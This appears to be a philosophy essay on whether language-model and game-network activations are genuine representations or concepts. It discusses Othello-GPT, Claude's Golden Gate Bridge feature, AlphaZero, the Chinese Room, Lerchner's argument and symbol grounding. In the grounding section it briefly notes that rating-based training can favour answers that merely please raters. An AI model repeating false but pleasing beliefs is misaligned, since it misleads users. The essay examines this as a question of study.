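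Two findings from the previous section make good test cases: the directions in Othello-GPT's activations that track whose disc is on each square, and the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is most active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. The word "feature" can cause confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a pattern inside the network and for what the pattern tracks. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and what it represents the content. In Claude's case, the vehicle is a list of numbers and the content is supposed to be a bridge. A theory of representation has to explain what connects them.

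### Carrying information

In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the signal, is 1. By this standard, mercury at the 20-degree mark of a working thermometer carries the information that the air is at 20 °C. But as Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), information in Dretske's sense can't be false, so a state that represented only the information it carried could never be mistaken.

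Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, uses a weaker measure called mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that a barometer predicts rain and dry weather correctly nine times in ten. The uncertainty about rain is 1 bit before anyone looks at the barometer and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the barometer provides 0.53 bits of information about rain.

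Both test cases carry information, since probes can read the Othello board and strong activations of the bridge feature are a good sign that the input is about the bridge. But this condition is very easy to meet. The thermometer meets it, and so do tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age.

### Being used

A system may also carry information that it never uses. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ in colour, and the differences happen to match some pattern in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the colours don't represent the pattern. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore counts information as represented only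 if the system uses it, and tests for that use by intervening on the activations.

Williams adds that the match between the state and the world must help explain why the system succeeds. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

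Yetman thinks the state need only play a causal role in robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. A tourist who lines up a map of Toronto with north and south reversed will reliably get lost, but still has a map of Toronto. Requiring success and requiring only robustness lead to different conclusions about a system that fails in an orderly way. If someone altered Othello-GPT's last layer so that it gave illegal moves the highest scores, its internal board would still explain exactly which moves it chose.

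Both versions lead to the same conclusion about the original Othello-GPT. When researchers edited the activations to flip a disc on the network's internal board, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, so its success at the game depends on how well the internal board matches the real one. The evidence for the bridge feature is weaker, because researchers turned it up far above its normal range. A better test would be to switch the feature off and ask Claude what the orange bridge in San Francisco is called.

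### Being able to be wrong

The mercury in a cracked thermometer only expands and contracts, and the reading is wrong only because the thermometer's makers meant it to show the temperature. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander proposed that living things get standards for being right or wrong without a maker. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts exist today. Similarly, an internal state has the function of tracking something if it persisted because it tracked that thing, and it is wrong when it fails to track it.

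Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. Williams, following Shea, explains that the habit lasted because most of those things were flies, which nourish frogs. So a frog that catches a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake, even though the speck was small, dark and moving.

Training can give internal states functions in the same way, because it keeps parameter changes that reduce the loss. Beckmann and Queloz cite this argument to show that a language model's states can be correct or incorrect. They also mention a less demanding view, which requires only that other people can judge whether the system has applied a state correctly. That requirement seems too weak, because people can also judge whether a thermometer's reading is correct.

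It is hard to say what function the Othello directions have. Training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, so their function may be to track only what affects the legal moves, just as the frog's state tracks food and not dark specks. The mistakes that Vafa and colleagues found fit this reading, because their networks often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. But a disc that makes no difference now can affect the legal moves five moves later, so there is some reason to think training favoured tracking every disc.

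After an edit, the network acts as if a black disc were white. If the edited state's function is to track that disc, the state is now wrong, although the experimenters caused the mistake. To find mistakes the network makes without an edit, one could check whether its rare illegal predictions would have been legal on the board the probes decode.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that Claude misapplied a concept when it described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. But researchers had forced the feature on, so the mistake doesn't show that the feature responds to the wrong inputs. A fairer test would use a photograph of the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that looks much like the Golden Gate. If the photograph strongly activated the feature and Claude then gave the wrong name, the feature would have failed in ordinary use.

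What counts as a mistake also depends on the stage of training. Williams points out that in pretraining, predicting a likely continuation reduces the loss even if the continuation is false. When people later rate a model's answers, they can mark false ones down. So a feature that first had the function of predicting what people write about the bridge could later acquire the function of getting facts about it right. This leaves open whether text alone can connect a feature to the actual bridge.

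If a random number generator happened to produce exactly Claude's parameters, the result would behave just like Claude. Theories based on history oddly imply that its states would have no functions and so could not be wrong. Millikan accepts the same conclusion about an accidental duplicate of a person. Harding holds that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent, while Yetman rejects this requirement.

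### Connections to other concepts

A parrot can learn to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The philosopher Robert Brandom uses this example to argue that reliable responses are not enough for a concept, because the parrot doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. According to conceptual role theories, defended by Gilbert Harman and Ned Block among others, a concept gets its content at least partly from its connections to other concepts. On this view, someone who doesn't know that bachelors are unmarried men lacks the concept of a bachelor.

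Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that nobody can say which connections matter. If they all do, two people who disagree about when the Golden Gate Bridge opened have different concepts of it and aren't disagreeing about the same thing. Defenders can reply that concepts may be similar without being identical, or that only a few central connections count, but they have to say how similar or how central.

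The Othello directions have very few connections. They connect the arrangement of discs to the legal moves but not to who is winning, because the moves in the training games were random and knowing who was winning would not have helped the network predict them.

The bridge feature probably has many more. Templeton and colleagues found that the features with the most similar directions included ones for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. These are associations, which nobody could infer just from the fact that something is the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe how a model could store a real inference. In a simplified picture, a single large weight from a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit to an "in San Francisco" unit turns on the second whenever the first is active. In real models, one weight matrix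 does this for thousands of overlapping directions at once. It can also lower an activation, which would let it store the fact that the bridge is not in Los Angeles.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested an inference of this kind in another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by asking it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The Texas features therefore worked as a step between Dallas and Austin, so the model was doing more than associating the two words.

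### Free recombination

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that thoughts have parts that people can rearrange. Anyone who can think that Ann is tired and that Tim is cold can also think that Ann is cold and that Tim is tired. More generally, someone who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of. Evans called this requirement the generality constraint and exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that a prime number is tired. A thermometer can't meet the constraint, because it has nothing to combine temperature with.

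Evans's constraint may be too strict. In 2009 Peter Carruthers argued that a creature has concepts if it can combine each of them with some others, and that honeybees can do this. People may not meet the strict version either, since there may be combinations that nobody can think.

Othello-GPT can combine any square with "mine", "yours" or "empty", which allows 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) boards. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, but researchers tested only a tiny fraction of the possible boards. The network also can't combine "mine" with anything except a square. It meets Carruthers's version of the constraint within the game, but it has no other kinds of thoughts to combine.

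A language model has far more to combine, and it must also represent which property belongs to which object. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports an early test with short texts about containers and their contents. Probes could often predict from the activations whether a chest was empty at a given point in a story. The researchers also took two texts in which different beakers were emptied and combined the activations for those two beakers. The model then tended to continue as if both were empty, which neither text had described.

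Recent work shows that models do this by several methods at once. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger gave nine language models lists of pairs such as "Ann loves pie" and then asked who loves pie. In short lists, the models mainly looked up the answer by its position. In longer lists this became unreliable for the middle pairs, so the models also relied on the word "pie" itself and on a kind of pointer to "Ann". A formula combining all three methods closely matched the models' predictions. McCoy and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, supports the idea that models store such pairings in a regular way.

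Models can also apply the same relation to many things. Williams describes a 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo and two colleagues, who found that a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a list of numbers to its activations. When they added the same list while the model was processing other countries, it moved "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". In 37 per cent of cases the list had no effect, so the model must have other ways of finding capitals.

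These results make it likely that Claude can combine the bridge with many properties, but none of them involved the bridge feature. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is a new combination, but a proper test would add the feature at ordinary strength to sentences about other things and check whether the model drew the right conclusions about a bridge that was, say, closed, painted green or for sale.

### The two cases compared

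The table shows which conditions researchers have tested, and how each case did.

| Condition | Thermometer | Othello board state | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries information | yes | tested: yes | tested: yes, when strongly active |
| The system uses it to succeed | no | tested: yes | partly tested: affects output far above its normal range |
| Can be wrong because of an acquired function | only by its makers' standards | partly tested: edits cause errors; unprompted errors not tested | partly tested: a forced error; ordinary errors not tested |
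| Has inferential connections | no | tested: yes, but only to legal moves | related features measured; inferences not tested |
| Recombines freely | no | tested: yes, but only squares with discs | not tested; other features in language models do |

The bridge feature is the better candidate for a concept, but there is stronger evidence that the Othello board state is a representation. The evidence is stronger partly because researchers can calculate every legal move for an edited Othello board, whereas nobody can list everything a model should conclude about a bridge.

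### Egan's deflationary view

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks most of this search for conditions is unnecessary. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) and earlier papers, she argues that a computational theory of an ability needs to specify the mathematical function a system computes and the internal structures that compute it. When scientists add that a structure represents an edge or a fly, they supply what she calls a "gloss", which helps people see how the computation is useful to the creature in its normal surroundings.

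One of Egan's examples comes from David Marr's theory of vision. An early stage of vision smooths the image and marks the places where brightness changes sharply, which in our world are often the edges of objects. In a world where light behaved differently, the same stage would compute the same function without finding any edges. Egan concludes that edges are not part of the theory itself. She denies only that the internal structures have a content such as "edge" apart from our purposes in describing them, not that they exist or cause behaviour.

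This applies naturally to the bridge feature. Its activation is a function of earlier activations, it changes later ones, and "Golden Gate Bridge" is a convenient label that people chose after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The Othello board is harder to treat as just a convenient label, because Egan accepts that states can represent numbers and other mathematical objects, and the board in Othello-GPT is just 64 places with three possible values each, with no physical discs.

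Shea defends a more substantial kind of content. When an internal state corresponds to something in the world and a system uses that correspondence to perform a task, the correspondence helps to explain why the system succeeds. Natural selection and learning tend to produce and preserve such arrangements, so we should expect to find them in nature. The mathematical function alone doesn't explain why the system succeeds. The calculator with the broken carrying circuit also computes a function perfectly, but not the one that gives the right sums. Egan can answer that the gloss's role is to relate the function to a task that interests us.

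Yetman argues that representations also make explanations simpler. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. If we say the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it, one explanation covers every route, whereas an account in terms of muscles and neurons would differ for each. This argument is stronger against purely physical descriptions than against Egan, because a mathematical function could also cover every route.

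The Othello experiments suggest another reply. Simple probes failed when researchers used the obvious labels, "black" and "white", and worked when they used "mine" and "yours". If content were only a gloss, researchers should have been free to use whichever labels they found most convenient. Egan could call this a discovery about the mathematics, since it concerned which linear function fits the activations, but it still shows that the choice of description depends on more than convenience. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be several useful ways to divide a network into parts and no single true one, but this is compatible with some divisions being wrong.

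The two sides would run the same experiments and mostly expect the same results. They disagree about whether a network could itself be wrong about the bridge, or wrong only by standards that people apply to it.

### Chess ideas that people lacked

The examples so far are things people already had words for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then looked for concepts in the network that people did not have.

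When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, z⁺, with those along a line it rejected, z⁻, and searched for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Such a v is a direction that might explain why AlphaZero preferred one plan to the other. To find out whether a direction was useful, they selected positions that fitted it and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They then tested the student on new positions of the same kind. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. From the rest, they removed another 27.1 per cent that they could reconstruct at least as well from the activations for human games as from those for AlphaZero's own games.

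The students trained on these positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. So the selected positions may partly have been good general chess lessons, rather than lessons in one particular idea.

The researchers then tried to teach the ideas to four leading grandmasters. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles that used the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles were based on the same idea. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

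| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did equally well on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears. The study also had no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and a group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this.

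In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that, several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new. The grandmaster's score on this idea rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

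A network may also depend less on human concepts as it gets closer to choosing a move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed another strong chess network for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 85 per cent in the early layers and typically fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in a deep one. The early layers still contain most of the board, from which a probe can work out where the knights are, whereas the deep layers may keep only what the network needs to choose its move. That would explain the drop more simply than the researchers' description of the deep layers as "alien".

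They also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The best method's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, which they take as evidence that the network memorises patterns and lacks the concepts. That conclusion is too strong, because the probes were trained only on ordinary chess and may themselves have failed to transfer.

Whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts depends on what counts as a concept. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to someone else and helps them with a task, and by that definition AlphaZero had the concepts before the grandmasters did. By the stricter conditions, the study mainly shows that the directions carry information about which plans AlphaZero prefers. In a test described in the earlier version of the paper, the researchers amplified directions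 inside the network, but only for concepts that already had human labels. The teaching used positions and moves, so it can't show whether AlphaZero relies on the new directions when it plays.

The grandmasters did more with the ideas than AlphaZero has been shown to do. One explained a quiet queen move by the squares it protected and the pawn advance it prepared, which connects the idea to others and gives reasons for it. The grandmasters may also have formed a different idea from the one the network uses, since even the researchers find it hard to say what two of their example puzzles have in common. Most likely, AlphaZero had useful representations that people lacked, and the grandmasters formed their own concepts by studying the moves those representations helped to explain.

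## Do the numbers mean anything to the system itself?

An electronic circuit has two input wires and one output wire, each at either 0 or 5 volts. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts stands for 1, the same circuit computes OR.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 0 V as 1 |
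|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, take this example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues and conclude that what a circuit computes always depends partly on how an observer reads its voltages. Egan treated "Golden Gate Bridge" as a label that people chose for a pattern of activations. On Bishop and Nasuto's view, even the numbers in that pattern are labels, because the chip itself contains only voltages.

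The wiring still limits the possible readings. Two binary inputs allow 16 different functions, but this circuit can compute only eight of them, even if someone labels each of its three wires separately. Exclusive-or is not one of the eight, because it gives 1 in two of the four cases and 0 in the other two, whereas this circuit always gives one output in a single case and the other output in the remaining three.

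The binary calculator described earlier shows the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose it has four wires for each number and adds 0101 and 0011 (5 and 3) to get 1000 (8). Someone who swaps 0 and 1 on every wire reads the inputs as 1010 and 1100, or 10 and 12, and the output, including the final carry, as 10111, or 23. Under this reading the calculator adds two numbers and then adds 1, which is a different but closely related function. No such swap will turn the calculator into a chess program. Bishop and Nasuto accept in a footnote that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, though they insist that some choice always remains.

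### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room while people outside passed in questions written in Chinese. He can't read Chinese and doesn't even know that these are questions. A rule book in English tells him which characters to send back in response to which shapes, and the rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to someone who understands them. Searle understands nothing, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. He later set out the reasoning in steps:

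1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a horse is about a horse.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them contents.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The story of the room is meant to support the third step. Searle considered the brain a machine, so he accepted that machines can think. But he thought a thinking machine needs the right physical powers as well as the right organisation.

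Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone memorises rules for rearranging unfamiliar marks, and the rules are binary addition in disguise. That person will add correctly without knowing it, so a process in someone's head can do something the person is unaware of. Understanding Chinese is far more than adding, but we still need some reason other than the person's own report to think that the process doesn't understand it.

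Our intuitions may also be unreliable at this scale. If a language model used each of a trillion parameters once per token, a person doing the multiplications by hand, one per second, would need about 32,000 years to produce one token. Nobody has a clear sense of whether a calculation that large could involve understanding.

Other critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle noted that these critics were conceding that handling symbols isn't enough. He also thought the robot wouldn't help, because if he were inside it, the camera would send him more symbols and his replies would move the arms, but he wouldn't know what any symbol meant.

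Critics also proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined operating a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for each connection between the cells. He opens and closes the valves according to the rules, and neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. He left it to scientists to find out what that power is.

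Some simulations produce the real thing, as when a computer simulating a pocket calculator gives real sums, so the comparison with rain does little to settle whether simulated understanding is real. The Chinese room argument doesn't establish whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and people who disagree about that will draw different conclusions from the water-pipe example.

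In 1996 the philosopher David Chalmers objected to the first step with a parody. Recipes are only marks on paper, marks on paper can't make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. This confuses a recipe on the page with the act of following it. Similarly, a stored program is purely formal, but a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. Searle could answer that flour is what makes a cake crumbly, and that computers may lack the equivalent of flour. But he would need a separate argument for that, because it doesn't follow from the fact that programs are formal.

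The newsletter essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models have made Searle's argument obsolete because the models place words on a map of meanings. In a toy version with scales for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to be close together.

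If Searle had a copy of this map in the room, he could look up the numbers and do the arithmetic and still not know that they had anything to do with snakes. As Bishop and Nasuto point out, his argument was about any program, so it covers neural networks too. But the map makes the critics' first answer more plausible, because the room would now contain something that relates words by the properties of what they name, which Searle's rule book did not obviously do.

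### Rocks, walls and traffic lights

Searle had previously granted that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that the symbols mean anything to them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he also argued that physics contains no symbols. A wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word-processing program, so under a suitable description the wall is running that program.

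Hilary Putnam had published a similar argument in 1988. For example, suppose a traffic light turns from green to amber to red and back to green, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different states. If we call the rock's first and last states "green", the second "amber" and the third "red", the rock has gone through the traffic light's program. Bishop uses this to attack the idea that the right computation is enough for consciousness, because if it were, and if rocks carry out every computation, rocks would be conscious.

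Chalmers replied in 1996 that the rock matches only one history of the traffic light. If the program keeps the light green until a pedestrian presses a button, then in any device that runs it, the light *would* have stayed green if nobody had pressed. Nothing in the rock corresponds to the button, and naming the rock's states afterwards doesn't establish what it would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers also required the parts of the program's states to match parts of the device, which rules out most of the remaining contrived matches.

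On Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation, we can describe what the circuit does without using 1 or 0. The next gate along the wire responds the same way to 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts, and differently to 0.2, so the hardware sorts voltages into two groups whatever anyone calls them. The circuit's output belongs to the higher group only when both inputs do. This is true whether we call the circuit AND or OR, a choice that depends on which group we label 1.

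Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this into a general distinction between labels and modelling choices. Swapping labels never changes what anyone should expect from an experiment on the device, so a label can't be wrong about it. Scientists can be wrong about where the device ends, which quantities to treat as variables and which changes to try, because these choices lead to predictions that experiments may contradict. Ma and Kanai propose that if any computational property matters for consciousness, it must stay the same under every harmless relabelling and be reflected in how the device responds when someone alters its state. A lookup table of stored answers doesn't meet these conditions, since its entries don't affect one another.

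This is a good answer to the rock and the wall, because it shows that a network's arithmetic has its own organisation, which researchers discover by editing activations and seeing the output change. But a state can have effects without being about anything. The circuit, for example, has a definite structure, yet few people would say that its voltages mean anything to it.

### Lerchner's argument

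Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who was expressing his own views and not the company's, published a new argument from observers in March 2026. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, starts from the standard account of what it is for a device to carry out a computation. The device moves from one physical state, p, to another, p′, while the program moves from an abstract state A to A′. A mapping f connects them:

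f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′

Lerchner argues that the device contains only p. If A is something like "red", it is a concept, and concepts exist only in creatures that have formed them from experience. Such a creature makes the mapping f when it decides to treat a range of voltages as one symbol. Lerchner calls this creature a "mapmaker" because "observer" sounds too passive for someone who has to create the symbols. In his view, consciousness has to come before concepts, and concepts before computation, so computation can't produce consciousness.

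Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret them, the voltages represent a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices. He grants that a transistor settles at a stable voltage without anyone's help, but he denies that this makes the voltage a symbol. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it does not change the computation if both values count as the same symbol.

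Lerchner concludes that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of and how that matter behaves, never because of its program. Lerchner doesn't claim that only living things can be conscious.

The argument also rules out understanding if concepts need experience and understanding needs concepts. The premise that symbols need someone to assign them isn't enough on its own, because a system might understand through its causal organisation, whatever labels people give its states. Lerchner holds that without an experience of red, a cluster of similar inputs is only a dense region in a space of numbers. This is close to assuming what he wants to prove, since anyone who thinks an unconscious system could have concepts will reject it. People blind from birth have never seen red but can still reason about stop signs and ripe tomatoes, though Lerchner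 could answer that they build on other experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires experience.

Lerchner also argues that what a symbol stands for has no effect on what a computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage passes a threshold, and it would do so even if the symbol stood for nothing. The same seems true of a nerve cell, which fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. Lerchner replies that in a living brain the physical process itself constitutes the experience, so the two can't be separated. An analysis of computation can't establish that claim about brains.

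Ma and Kanai accept Lerchner's point about labels but reject the rest of his argument. The melody example uses a single series of voltages, which can be read in many ways. A working machine can produce many different series, and changing its state halfway through will have one result in a music box and another in a device that responds to share prices. Ma and Kanai expect a defender of Lerchner to reply that choosing which changes to try is itself a way of assigning symbols. They answer that the two differ because only the choice of changes can be mistaken.

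Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner. They grant that voltages act on one another whether or not anyone is watching. But they argue that saying two machines have "the right organisation" places them in a type, and that types are abstract, so someone has to decide what belongs in them. This argument also undermines their own view. They think that consciousness depends on metabolism, by which living things continually rebuild themselves, and metabolism is also a type, one that includes both oaks and mice. If oaks and mice can belong to the same type without anyone deciding that they do, so can two machines.

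Bishop and Nasuto also discuss an objection by Ron Chrisley, who points out that something can contribute to a result without being enough to produce it. Driving a McLaren doesn't guarantee a Grand Prix win, but a driver can still win in one, partly because of the car. Similarly, even if Lerchner has shown that computation alone doesn't produce consciousness, a computer might have whatever else is needed. They reply that the physical processes alone would then produce consciousness, and "computation" would only be our name for some of them.

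### Symbol grounding and the octopus

A narrower problem is how anything inside a machine could refer to something outside it. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unknown characters using other unknown characters, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes it from Searle's problem. Harnad wanted to know how symbols could be meaningful without an interpreter, and he was hopeful about the answer. He suggested that a neural network could connect a few basic words to sensory input. A system that could pick out horses and stripes in this way could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

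Language models use lists of numbers in place of symbols. These lists are less arbitrary than the characters in a dictionary, because training gives similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts. But having similar lists for "apple" and "banana" doesn't establish what either word refers to, so the problem of how symbols get their meaning also applies to these numbers.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Once it predicts them well enough, it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon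 out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to communicate with it, and they conclude that nobody can learn this relation from the expressions alone.

The first of the story's two claims is that a system trained only on text will fail when it meets something new. Bender and Koller sent the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Models in 2026 give sensible advice, partly because they have trained on a great deal of writing by people who know about bears, while the octopus had heard only two islanders chatting. So this claim has been a poor prediction about language models.

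The other claim is that even a perfect reply wouldn't be about bears. Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves, illustrates this. If we reflect an Othello board across its diagonal, the squares C5 and E3 change places, and every legal game turns into another legal game. The moves in the training games were random, so a game and its reflection were equally likely. The network received each square as an arbitrary token, so the training data would fit just as well if the token that people write as C5 stood for E3, and so on for the rest of the board. The network has learned how the squares are related, but that isn't enough to determine which square each token stands for.

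History settles what "C5" refers to, because the program that produced the games wrote "C5" when a disc went on C5. Similarly, of two identical thermometers, one shows the temperature of the kitchen and the other that of the bedroom because of where they hang. A network's states may also get their reference partly from what caused the text the network was trained on.

### Grounding through training

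Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a view of this kind. They separate five things that people mean by grounding:

- referential: a state is connected to the thing it is about
- sensorimotor: it is connected to perception and movement
- relational: it is connected to other words or states
- communicative: speakers have adjusted their use of it to one another
- epistemic: it is connected to a store of knowledge

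They argue that only the first matters for the problem. The others connect representations with one another, or assume that some representations already have meaning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with this but holds that they haven't solved the problem.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, people wrote about the opening, and a model's activations reflect what they wrote. The second condition relies on theories in which selection gives states their functions. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought the best case for meeting it was further training on people's ratings, which can favour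 states that help the model get the facts right. Some models might acquire such functions in limited areas without any ratings.

On this view, a model trained only on text could refer to a bridge it has no way of seeing. Most people who refer to Aristotle have likewise only read or heard about him.

Raters reward answers that they believe, and sometimes answers that merely please them, so training will favour repeating a false belief if it is common among raters. One could then say that the model's states have the function of tracking what raters think, just as one could say that a frog's state tracks small dark specks. I think the model's states still refer to the world in many cases, because raters who check a date are responding to the facts. This is much less clear for matters that raters can't check.

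Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't argue that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what their result contributes in that case. One answer is that it removes an obstacle, since it would be hard to see how a model could understand the world if nothing inside it could be about the world. Even if some of its states are about the world, the model may not meet other requirements for understanding.

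The philosopher Holger Lyre treats grounding as a matter of degree. He argues that language models have some grounding in the roles their states play, in their contact with a community of speakers and in their causal links to the world. He also argues that they already understand language in an elementary way. His main evidence is that they extract regularities of the world from text, which he says gives them an "indirect causal grounding".

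*Do LMMs really train themselves?* objects to the weight Lyre puts on "self-learning". Engineers use "self-supervised" for training in which the text supplies its own targets, for example by hiding a word that the model has to predict. Lyre contrasts this with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose makers programmed its rules of thumb. But engineers also choose how words are hidden, and the model doesn't set its own goals or decide how to change its weights. The objection is correct, and it removes one of Lyre's reasons for treating modern systems as special. It weakens his evidence less, because a network that has recovered the state of an Othello board has done so regardless of who chose the training task. The reflected board is a bigger problem for him, since it shows that a model of the world's structure doesn't by itself connect to the world. Lyre also needs causal links to the world, which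 in text pass through other people.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that text from a chatbot has no meaning, however useful it may be. The argument has two premises: words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if they are produced with certain intentions, and language models can't have such intentions.

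To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would say that Sita's statement is false, although her listeners could interpret it in a way that makes it true. What she meant by "bat" therefore depends on what she had in mind. The same goes for "she" in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and for "boot", which is footwear in Canada and may be part of a car in Britain. More generally, any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so something about the speaker has to connect the string to the conventions of English.

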